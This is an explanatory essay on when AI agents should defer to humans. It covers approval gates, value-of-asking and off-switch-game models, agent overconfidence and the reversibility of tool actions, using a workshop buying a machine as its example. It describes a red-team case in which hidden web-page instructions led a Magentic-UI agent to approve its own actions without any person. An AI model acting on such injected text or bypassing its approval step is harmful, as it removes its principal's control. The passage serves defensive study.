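# When AI Agent Decisions Require Human Involvement

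## What counts as a human decision in an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as send messages, move files, fill in web forms and make payments. It acts on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation that it works for. An agent's mistakes can take effect directly, as when it wires money to the wrong account, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's bad advice. Designers, companies and regulators have therefore had to work out which acts an agent may do alone and which a person must decide first. The usual prescription is to keep a "human in the loop", but that phrase covers several quite different arrangements, including some in which no person makes a decision.

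### The working cycle, and where a person can enter it

Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. Software around the model, known as the harness, turns some of that text into *tool calls*, which instruct other programs to do things like search a site, open a file or pay an invoice. Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the resulting cycle in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026. Given a goal, the model works out a next step, calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the following step. This continues until the model judges the goal met or something stops it. The harness also holds the passwords and spending limits, so what an agent can do depends on the harness as well as the model.

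Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, makes the cycle easy to follow because it displays each step beside a live browser window. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe an employee who needs a seat on the next day's shuttle to work. She types the request, and the agent drafts a plan in plain language. She supplies the right booking link, clarifies the pick-up spot and presses "Accept"; the plan does not run until she does. Partway through, she takes over the browser and picks a different seat. The agent then asks her to enter her payment details and approve the booking. At the end, she traces its steps to check that it booked the correct shuttle.

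That small errand includes every point at which a person can enter an agent's work: setting the goal, answering a question, approving an act, watching and interrupting, and reviewing afterwards. These are poor substitutes for one another. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later tool call, while an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Reviewing afterwards helps with the next errand, but it helps with this one only if someone can still undo the act. Zhu and Cai also write that if the agent does something irreversible before it asks, the exchange notifies the person rather than giving them control.

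### In the loop and on the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation it meant the operator who must prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons it meant the person who authorises a consequential action, and in machine learning it meant the person whose labels and corrections train the system. With AI agents, all three roles fall to one user, so a person who wants a shuttle seat has to supervise the agent that books it.

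*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, which is in effect what happens if the person does nothing. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce its result without their contribution; Baum and Laux compare this to a gate. A person is *on the loop* if the process runs by default and they can step in to stop or change it, like a switch. An agent that waits for a yes before it pays has someone in the loop. An agent that announces "I will pay at five o'clock unless you object" has someone on the loop. If the person is on a plane with their phone off, the first agent won't pay, but the second will pay at five. A widely used scale of automation makes this difference look small by placing the two arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6.

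An *approval gate* is a point where the agent stops and may continue only if a person approves. Being on the loop takes more varied forms: a person may watch live and intervene, set limits in advance, such as a spending ceiling, or read the logs each week, which is too late to stop last week's actions but still allows changes to the settings. The same person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and can override the route (on the loop). Its emergency braking is too quick for anyone to correct, although the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

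This test sorts people by their causal position, not by whether they decided anything. Magentic-UI's software treats the user as another agent on the team, and the lead agent can assign her steps of the plan. These can include solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out. If the booking site requires one and the agent cannot solve it, the booking cannot go ahead without the user. The test therefore counts her as a gate, even though she has decided nothing.

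She supplies *human labour* there, which only carries out an act. A *human decision* is a choice that settles whether or how the agent acts, made by a person who could have chosen otherwise. Human labour can increase without any increase in human control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers AI agents that delegate tasks to people, among other cases, and notes that ride-hailing and logistics software already assigns and sequences workers' jobs and sets performance measures. A ride-hailing driver therefore decides rather little about the ride, even though it can't happen without a driver.

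The words "could have chosen otherwise" also rule out many approvals. Data-protection regulators had already faced this problem with automated decisions about individuals. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK regulator (ICO), a decision is solely automated in law if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and a rubber stamp does not qualify. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish regulator (AEPD) looks for someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a case where people lacked that authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group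 had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Those rules concern decisions about people, not purchases like a shuttle seat, but the test carries over well enough. A click on "approve" is a human decision only if the person can see what the action is, can refuse it, and can count on a refusal to stop it.

### Four responses before an act

An agent faces the question of whether to involve a human each time it is about to call a tool. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should ask, distinguishes four responses. The agent can act. It can *ask for permission* when it knows exactly what to do but the user should approve it first. It can *ask for information* when it lacks a fact it needs to do the task correctly. Or it can refuse for a reason other than missing permission or information, such as that the act would do harm.

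An agent's requests for information and for permission look alike because both are questions to the user. "Which of the two final reports do you mean?" is a request for information, and a better memory or search might make it unnecessary. "May I permanently delete this file?" is a request for permission, which the agent would still need even if it knew everything about the file.

An agent may also have good reason to pause without needing a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, list three gaps that should stop a tool call. The agent may lack an input, as when it is told to "give Sarah a bonus" but doesn't know which Sarah or how much. It may lack authority, because the next step creates a commitment that the user has not explicitly approved. Or it may be unable to confirm the current state, as when a web page doesn't show whether the last click worked. In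 that last case, the agent should first run one limited check and involve a person only if the check fails. When authority is missing, they want the agent's request to name the specific act and what it will change, rather than just ask "Are you sure?", so that the person approves something concrete.

### A machine for a workshop

Suppose the owner of a metal workshop with five employees can't afford a new milling machine, so he or she tells an agent to find and buy a good second-hand one for up to €20,000. There are five different reasons to involve a person in this ordinary purchase.

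The agent finds two candidates. One is old, sturdy and available tomorrow for €12,000. The other is newer and more precise, but it costs €19,000 and will take three weeks to arrive. Which is better depends on how badly three idle weeks would hurt and on what work the owner hopes to win next year. The owner knows these things but has never written them down, so the agent doesn't have the information it needs to choose.

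She prefers the newer machine, but its seller will hold it only for a non-refundable deposit of €2,000. Until this point, the agent could have dropped any line of enquiry at no cost. It needs to involve her now because the payment can't be undone, whatever comes to light later.

The next step is the contract, which spreads the balance over two years. The agent understands the terms but may not have permission to accept them, because "find and buy" does not obviously include "borrow". Zhu and Cai make the same point about the instruction "handle my travel", which leaves open whether the agent may make a non-refundable purchase. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, takes its standard from the law that governs human agents, under which an agent may take binding steps only within the authority granted and must ask before going beyond it.

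The instalments are also a debt. If the workshop stops paying, the seller needs someone to pursue, and the agent has no money or standing of its own. Someone else must therefore be accountable for the purchase, which means explaining it and bearing its consequences. This would be true even if the owner had permitted every line of the contract, because permission only covers what the agent may do.

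Finally, the machine is in a shed 200 kilometres away. Photographs will not show a worn spindle, so someone has to go there, switch the machine on and listen. A mechanic hired to do this supplies labour, and his report is information for the owner to weigh. He makes a human decision only if she has agreed to let him decide whether to buy it.

We can ask of each of the five needs whether it would remain if the agent made no mistakes of skill, meaning that it misread no listing, valued machines better than any dealer and never mistyped an account number. The answer may differ from one need to another. Mozannar and colleagues believe that people will stay essential as agents improve, to preserve human agency, resolve unforeseen ambiguities and help agents adapt to a changing world. They state this belief at the start of a paper about a prototype, and their experiments do not test it. *Capability*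 is how well an agent can do a task, which is separate from whether it does what its principal wants. For example, an agent that negotiates brilliantly might close the deal on Friday when the owner would rather have waited.

### How one system draws the line

Magentic-UI decides when to involve the user by labeling each type of action as always, never, or maybe irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user to approve or reject it. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the system proceeds without asking. Clicking a button is maybe irreversible, since a click can open a menu or spend €2,000. For these actions, a second language model judges whether approval is needed, based on the proposed action and what has happened so far.

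The judge's written criteria require user approval for any action that could affect the user's safety or security, cause changes that are irreversible or take a lot of work to undo, or affect other people. They also require approval for actions that involve private data or significantly alter the system. The instructions list submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase as actions that need approval, and an innocuous search query as one that does not. When unsure, the judge must require approval. Users can also set the system to ask before every action.

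Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve people use the system for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Participants wanted to be asked about payments, emails and subscriptions. Half of them thought it needless to approve adding an item to the cart. Needless requests are also a problem because people who approve one harmless act after another stop paying attention (*approval fatigue*). Four participants asked for a third option besides yes and no. This seems reasonable, since the owner who hesitates over a deposit may want to offer half of it, and she can't tell the agent that with a yes or no. One-hour sessions with twelve people cannot establish which actions should require approval, but they suggest that users would draw the line close to "irreversible or potentially harmful".

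The developers also attacked their own system with 24 scenarios, including web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. None succeeded against the default configuration. In an experimental version with the protections switched off, running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, such instructions got the agent to log into Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its actions itself, without any person involved. The approval step therefore has to be engineered so that the agent cannot reach it, however well the judge decides which actions need approval.

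Applied to the workshop, the rule would stop the agent at the deposit and the contract, but not at the choice between the two machines, because comparing listings is mostly searching and scrolling, which are reversible. Magentic-UI can separately ask clarifying questions, but it is instructed to interrupt the user as little as possible with them, and an agent that sees nothing unclear in "a good second-hand one" will not ask. The agent would then first request the owner's approval at the payment page, after it had already picked the machine.

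## When asking a person is worth its cost

Magentic-UI pauses an agent based on the type of action. A click that might spend money needs approval, however likely the purchase is to be right. An older line of research evaluates each action separately, weighing the likelihood and harm of a mistake against the burden of interrupting someone. The *value of asking* is the expected gain from letting a person decide instead of having the agent make its best choice alone. The agent should ask when that value is positive.

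### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that she wanted to put something in her calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

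Horvitz gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. An appointment that the user wanted scores high, and one that pops up over her work for no reason scores low. If *p* is the probability that she wants an appointment, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for doing nothing and asking have the same form, so each option is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the best choice at any value of *p* is the option with the highest line. Asking is normally slightly worse than acting if she wanted the appointment, and much less annoying if she didn't.

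Suppose, for illustration, that making the appointment is worth 1 if she wanted it and 0 if she didn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if she wanted it and 0.8 if she didn't, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.7. LookOut should then do nothing when *p* is below about 17%, act when it is above about 88%, and ask in between. If she is concentrating on something else, so that asking is worth 0.2 less either way, asking is best only when *p* is between 50% and 62.5%. If asking is worth another 0.1 less, it is never best, and LookOut should switch from doing nothing to acting at about 57%.

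The same uncertainty can justify a question at one moment and not at another. Horvitz's team timed how long people looked at an email before turning to their calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages. LookOut used these timings to delay its offer until the user was likely to be ready.

The answer to a question must also be capable of changing something. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a broader framework, states that the information in an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation, or the value of its later options. An agent that would order the same drill bits whatever the workshop owner replied learns nothing useful from her reply. Authorisation is included because needing permission is a separate reason to ask.

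Agents built on language models can run the same calculation. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then considers the possible answers to a question and estimates how good its best action would be after each one. The agent asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and an online shop where they had removed details from the requests, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt". The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence drops below a fixed level. The calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning. One reason is that a confidence level doesn't account for the stakes, and in these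 tests a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal.

### The off-switch game

Horvitz's formulas take the utility of asking as given. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derive it from how the person responds. They were studying whether a machine would let people turn it off, but their model describes an approval gate equally well. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, stress that the model covers any case in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

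The agent is considering an act that is worth *U* to the person. *U* may be negative, and the agent has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The agent can act at once, propose the act and wait, or do nothing, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either stops the act or lets it go ahead.

| Agent's choice | Person stops the act | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
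| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the first two rows shows what asking adds to acting at once: a person who can say no turns a bad *U* into 0. Let π(*U*) be the probability that she approves an act worth *U*, and let E stand for the average over the agent's beliefs. The value of asking is then

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

which is what the agent expects from waiting, minus the better of acting and doing nothing.

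Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a faultless person, who approves an act exactly when it does her no harm. When the agent asks such a person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks *U* could be either above or below zero. Waiting yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, so it does at least as well as either acting or doing nothing in every case, and therefore on average. An agent that would otherwise have acted avoids the losses she prevents, and one that would have done nothing gains the benefit of the good acts she approves.

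All of this assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the person and is unsure only about what would benefit her. An agent with a different goal doesn't have this reason to wait, however good her judgement is.

Suppose the workshop's agent finds a set of cutting tools on clearance. If they fit the owner's machine, buying them saves her €10. If they don't, she loses €50, because the shop takes no returns. The agent puts the chance of a fit at 0.9, so buying without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = €4. If the owner knows for certain which tools fit, asking her first raises the expected value to 0.9 × 10 = €9, because she blocks the purchase if they don't fit. The €5 gain is the expected loss she prevents, 0.1 × 50.

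A better agent, wrong only once in a hundred times, would gain €0.50 by asking. But if the wrong tools could also damage the machine, so that a mistake costs €500, the gain is €5 again. If the person asked never makes mistakes, the value of asking is the agent's chance of error times the size of the loss, as long as acting is still better than doing nothing. A tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't change the value of asking if people respond by trusting the agent with purchases where a mistake costs ten times as much.

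With the stakes held fixed, the value of asking a person falls to zero as the agent's uncertainty disappears, and it falls faster than the uncertainty does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot this value for a bell-shaped (normal) belief about *U*. With an average of 4, their formula gives a value of 1.58 when the standard deviation is 8, 0.33 when it is 4, and 0.02 when it is 2. The person helps only by preventing actions for which *U* is below zero, and the part of the curve below zero shrinks quickly as the standard deviation falls.

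An agent that is certain what a person wants expects to gain nothing by asking her, even if her answers are always right, so any drawback to asking is enough reason for it to decide alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves this for an agent that learns a person's tastes, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto, from her past choices. The result holds even if the agent is wrong about those tastes. In 1,000 simulated runs, each with 30 slightly unreliable choices to learn from, agents that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes left the decision to the person, while an agent that kept only its single best estimate never did.

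### When the person makes mistakes

Asking a person is useful only to the extent that her answer depends on what the act is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person whose answers ignore the act's merits to lightning that happens to cut the power. If she approves, say, 70% of acts regardless of merit, then waiting for her answer yields 70% of the act's expected value. The agent can always do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and doing nothing.

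That link can be too weak to justify asking a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car's task is clear, and the child can't tell good driving from bad, so a large off switch within the child's reach would make the journey more dangerous.

To study the cases in between, they assume a person who errs mostly when little is at stake: π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. She approves a worthless act half the time, but an act worth 5β more than 99% of the time. For a bell-shaped belief with average μ and standard deviation σ,

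Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(override)

Here π′ measures how steeply her approval rises as acts get better, and an override is any answer that goes against the agent's best guess. The σ² term is the benefit of her judgement. The |μ| term is the loss her overrides would cause if they were random. As the agent becomes certain, σ² goes to zero and only the loss is left, so Δ is negative.

Real people's errors need not follow that curve. Wängberg and colleagues show that for any belief and any pattern of errors, five numbers settle the matter: how likely the act is to be good, what it gains on average if good, what it loses on average if bad, and how often the person judges good acts and bad acts correctly. Let *p* be the chance that the act is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, and *G* the gain if it isn't. The person catches a share *q* of bad acts and wrongly blocks a share *r* of good ones,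 and asking her costs *c*. Then

acting alone is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

asking is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*G* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L* − *c*

and where acting beats doing nothing, asking gains the difference:

*pLq* − (1 − *p*)*Gr* − *c*

The value of asking the owner is the losses she prevents, minus the value of the good actions she blocks and the cost of her time. Suppose she approves purchases on her phone between jobs. She catches half of the bad ones and blocks one in twenty of the good ones. For now, assume her time costs nothing.

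| Agent's error rate | Loss from a mistake | Acting alone | Gain from asking a faultless owner | Gain from asking the distracted owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €50 | €4.00 | €5.00 | €2.05 |
| 1% | €50 | €9.40 | €0.50 | −€0.25 |
| 1% | €500 | €4.90 | €5.00 | €2.00 |

In the middle row, her occasional wrong refusals cost more than she saves by catching the agent's rare mistakes, so the agent serves her better by not asking. With a possible loss of €50, asking her is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above about 2%. If checking each request takes 50 cents' worth of her attention, that threshold rises to about 4%.

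Asking also stops being worthwhile when the agent's error rate is too high. Once the agent is wrong more than one time in six, doing nothing beats acting without review, so asking has to be compared with doing nothing. The distracted owner lets half of the bad purchases through, and at a 30% error rate these lose more than the good ones bring in. Above about 27%, the agent should drop the purchase rather than send it to her. As in LookOut, the agent should act when it is nearly sure, ask in the middle range, and do nothing when the action is likely enough to be bad. A poor reviewer narrows the middle range from both ends.

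DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that if the human is always right, an agent should act alone only if its probability of being correct is at least 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the minimum is 75%. Two other papers allow for a helper who can be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can pass its task to a senior one, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers staff who check what software has read from financial documents. Leaving aside the cost of any work the junior agent still has to do, both find that the minimum is the helper's probability of being right minus *c*/*L*. For a helper who is right 95% of the time, a €2 review and a €50 loss, the minimum is 91%.

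Under that rule, the minimum rises towards 95% as the stakes rise, but never exceeds it. An agent that is right 97% of the time should not hand over to this helper even if a mistake would cost millions. This differs from the last row of the table, where a large loss made it worth asking even a distracted owner who misses half of the mistakes, because the two models give the helper different powers. The senior agent and the document checker produce the final answer, so their own errors incur the full loss. The owner can only block a purchase, and when she blocks a good one she misses a €10 saving. A veto can therefore be worth having at stakes where handing over the whole decision would make things worse.

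All of these numbers can change. Approval fatigue can make a reviewer less reliable with each further request, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes in its model, but how often people actually catch an agent's errors has to be measured. The loss from a mistake depends on whether it can be corrected afterwards. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues let simulated users easily correct an agent's answer, and by their method's estimate, asking first was often no better than answering and then accepting the correction. If the workshop could send the tools back for €5 postage, a mistake would cost €5 instead of €50, and at a 10% error rate asking the distracted owner would lose 20 cents. A permanent loss makes asking more worthwhile, and it also rules out learning from the mistake.

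### If the agent's probabilities are wrong

Every formula so far relies on the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose its real error rate on the tools is 10% but it estimates 1%. The agent calculates that asking the distracted owner would lose €0.25, so it buys without asking, even though asking would have gained €2.05. The owner won't notice a pattern, because the agent never asks her about the purchases where it is most overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent would be hard to correct and an underconfident one would be of little use.

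Today's agents are mostly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and then asked the same models to judge the finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average but succeeded 35% of the time. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that two later models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, overestimated their final scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated an average 62% chance of solving each of the 87 open mathematical conjectures it had chosen, and solved nine.

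Models also differ in how much confidence they require before acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and let them go ahead or pass the case to a human. GPT-5-mini passed half of its cases to a human when the stated accuracy was 53%. The smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%, and two other models were so cautious that their estimated halfway point was above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted these levels. In 66% of cases where the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were. The researchers also prove that expected cost rises the more a model overestimates or underestimates its accuracy.

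More reasoning alone does not fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, even on equally ambiguous requests. The same models did better when the software around them made them compare the value of asking with the value of acting. On household tasks, they then satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and they asked about a fifth as many questions.

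Overconfident estimates can still be useful if they are higher for the tasks that the agent gets right. On the mathematical conjectures, the agent had given a success a higher estimate than a failure about 71% of the time. The developer can record how often the agent succeeds when it reports 90%, and use that rate in place of the 90%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence scores work for ranking but not as probabilities, and recommends this kind of correction.

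The correction cannot improve how well an agent's estimates rank its tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. But the model's estimates ranked a success above a failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent that reports about 35% for every task is right on average, but its estimates don't help the person choose which tasks to look at.

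Better estimates need more information or different training. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed tasks that the models had given a confidence of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The instruction also seemed to improve the ranking for Gemini and Claude, but the sample was too small to be sure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent for confidence that matches its results. In two text-based environments, small models learned to tell earlier which tasks they would fail, but there was much weaker evidence that they could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A test in a simulated web shop was inconclusive.

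DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to write out the expected-cost calculation before deciding. It then made the right choice in essentially every case, including on a type of decision that was not in its training. But the prompt gave the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%, because the training had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one.

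When an act could cause a large loss, a fixed rule may be better than an estimate of the agent's error rate. With a possible loss of €500, asking the distracted owner is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above roughly 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the agent would need about 1,500 purchases of the same kind without a mistake. Few workshops will ever have such a record, so a fixed rule like Magentic-UI's, which requires approval for every purchase, is easier to defend than a calculation with an invented error rate. The calculation is more useful for small, frequent acts, because a record builds up quickly.

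### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. This is rarely true of real agents, which may have read 300 listings that the owner will never open. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an agent sometimes does better by not asking, even if the person reasons perfectly and answering takes her no time.

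In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

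| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to decide from the version alone. On 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she says no. On 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. Across all four cases, always asking is worth 1. The agent can instead run legacy code without asking, since the worst that can happen is a harmless failure, and ask only about modern code, which might crash the computer. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the agent and user can do if the agent can only act, ask or stop.

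Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and that never asking is optimal if the agent knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these extremes, it can be optimal to ask a better-informed person less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the agent asks less often under the best plan, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

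The paper shows that always asking is optimal again if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed. In the file example, "This is modern code. Shall I run it?" lets the user approve only the two good combinations, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than any plan without the message. Partial messages are less dependable. In some of the paper's games, allowing the agent one extra message changes its behavior from always asking to hardly ever asking.

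The user can also tell the agent which version she runs. The agent can then decide alone, and the result is again worth 2. Whether the user should inform the agent or the agent should inform the user depends on whose information is easier to pass on. A version number takes one word, so here the agent can ask for information instead of permission. The workshop owner's sense of which jobs she wants next year is much harder to put into a message than the details of two milling machines, so it makes more sense for the agent to describe the machines and let her choose.

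These examples assume a single round, a person who makes no reasoning errors, and no penalty for asking questions. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice. They also point out that a payoff table may omit some of what the person cares about, so the plan with the highest payoff may not be the one she wants. The result does weaken the case for approval requests that give the person no new information. If the request is only "Run the script?", a user of version 1.0 has to guess. Adding that the script only works on version 2.0 gives her the fact she needs to say no.

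## Acts that cannot be undone

The value of interrupting the distracted owner about the cutting tools depended on whether the workshop could return them. An agent therefore needs to know which of its acts it can undo, and a label like Magentic-UI's "always irreversible" makes this seem easier to establish than it is. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time is linear. The owner cannot recover an afternoon that her agent wasted on a bad lead, but she would be unlikely to want to approve every search in advance to prevent this.

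### How hard an act is to undo

For practical purposes, an act is *irreversible* if nobody can undo its effects soon enough to matter with acceptable expense and effort. How irreversible it is depends on how much expense and effort undoing the effects would take, how long that stays possible, and whether outsiders have already reacted.

| Act | What it takes to restore things | How long that stays possible | Have outsiders reacted? |
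|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a file to the trash | One click | Until someone empties the trash | No |
| Deleting a backup | Another copy, if one exists | Until the storage provider erases the data | No |
| Sending an email | Nothing removes it from the reader's memory, though a correction may help | A few seconds, if the mail program delays sending | Yes, once someone reads it |
| Paying a non-refundable deposit | The seller's goodwill | Perhaps until the seller turns away another buyer | Yes |

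Deleting a backup removes the means of undoing a later mistake. It does no visible harm at the time, so an agent that looks only at immediate effects will underestimate the risk.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever wants it back must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of everything the agent did may meet only the first requirement.

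They use these requirements to sort agents' tools into five classes, each with a suggested policy. An agent may freely use tools that change nothing. If it can restore the earlier state exactly, it may act and then notify the user. If it can only compensate for the change, at a known, limited cost, it should ask first or stay within a budget the user has already approved. If recovery would need a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, it should ask every time. It should never take irreversible actions, the fifth class, on its own. The classes don't measure harm. Buying a non-refundable cup of coffee is irreversible, and an action the agent can compensate for may still hurt someone in the meantime.

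Assigning a tool to a class takes judgement. Sufi re-rated a sample of 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions and agreed with the draft labels on only 75. The draft had called 31 of the tools exactly restorable, while Sufi's ratings left two in that class. Some of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change or who could reverse it.

The name of a command is also a poor guide to whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. In another experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A merge that compared both versions with the original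 removed only the agent's edit, but where the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it made no change and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences instead of by the command. It points out that reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a published release. Disclosure is the clearest case of an act that cannot be undone, because once a stranger has seen a customer list, restoring a backup does not change that. An agent can also disclose data through an act that looks like reading. If it has the list in memory and opens a web address that contains part of it, the site's owner receives that part.

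Waghmare and Sufi tested two approval rules on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful act. A rule requiring approval before every change would have paused 18 of those acts. A second rule, which also treated opening a web page as a possible disclosure once the agent had read any data, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule would have raised approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904.

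The cost of undoing an action can be uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that puts an item in a cart and orders it. Most steps cost 1 unit, and returning a parcel costs 10. Undoing the order, so that the item is back in the cart, costs at least 3 units before shipping and at least 12 afterwards. But the item may sell out before the agent can add it again, and the agent would then have to repeat its search, perhaps many times, so there is no guarantee that the total will stay at 12. Canonaco and colleagues argue that only a guaranteed maximum cost limits the risk, and that an action without an acceptable maximum may need a person's approval. In a set of standard planning puzzles, they found a possible way to undo 900 actions, but a guaranteed maximum cost for only 383.

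### What waiting is worth

If an agent can't undo an act, it may do better to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why, using decisions about land. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but one who builds this year cannot restore the valley. If the developer will know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting lets them use that information to decide whether to build. Economists call the value of that information to someone who has kept the choice open *option value* (or *quasi-option value*, to distinguish it from an older concept based on risk aversion).

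The workshop's deposit has the same structure. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of winning a large order for precision parts and will hear on Friday. If she wins the order, the newer machine is worth €6,000 more to her than its full price. If she doesn't, she won't want the machine and will lose any deposit she has paid. For now, assume the seller will still have the machine on Friday.

| | She wins the order | She loses the order | Average |
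|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the €2,000 deposit today | +€6,000 | −€2,000 | €2,000 |
| Wait, and pay on Friday only if she wins | +€6,000 | €0 | €3,000 |

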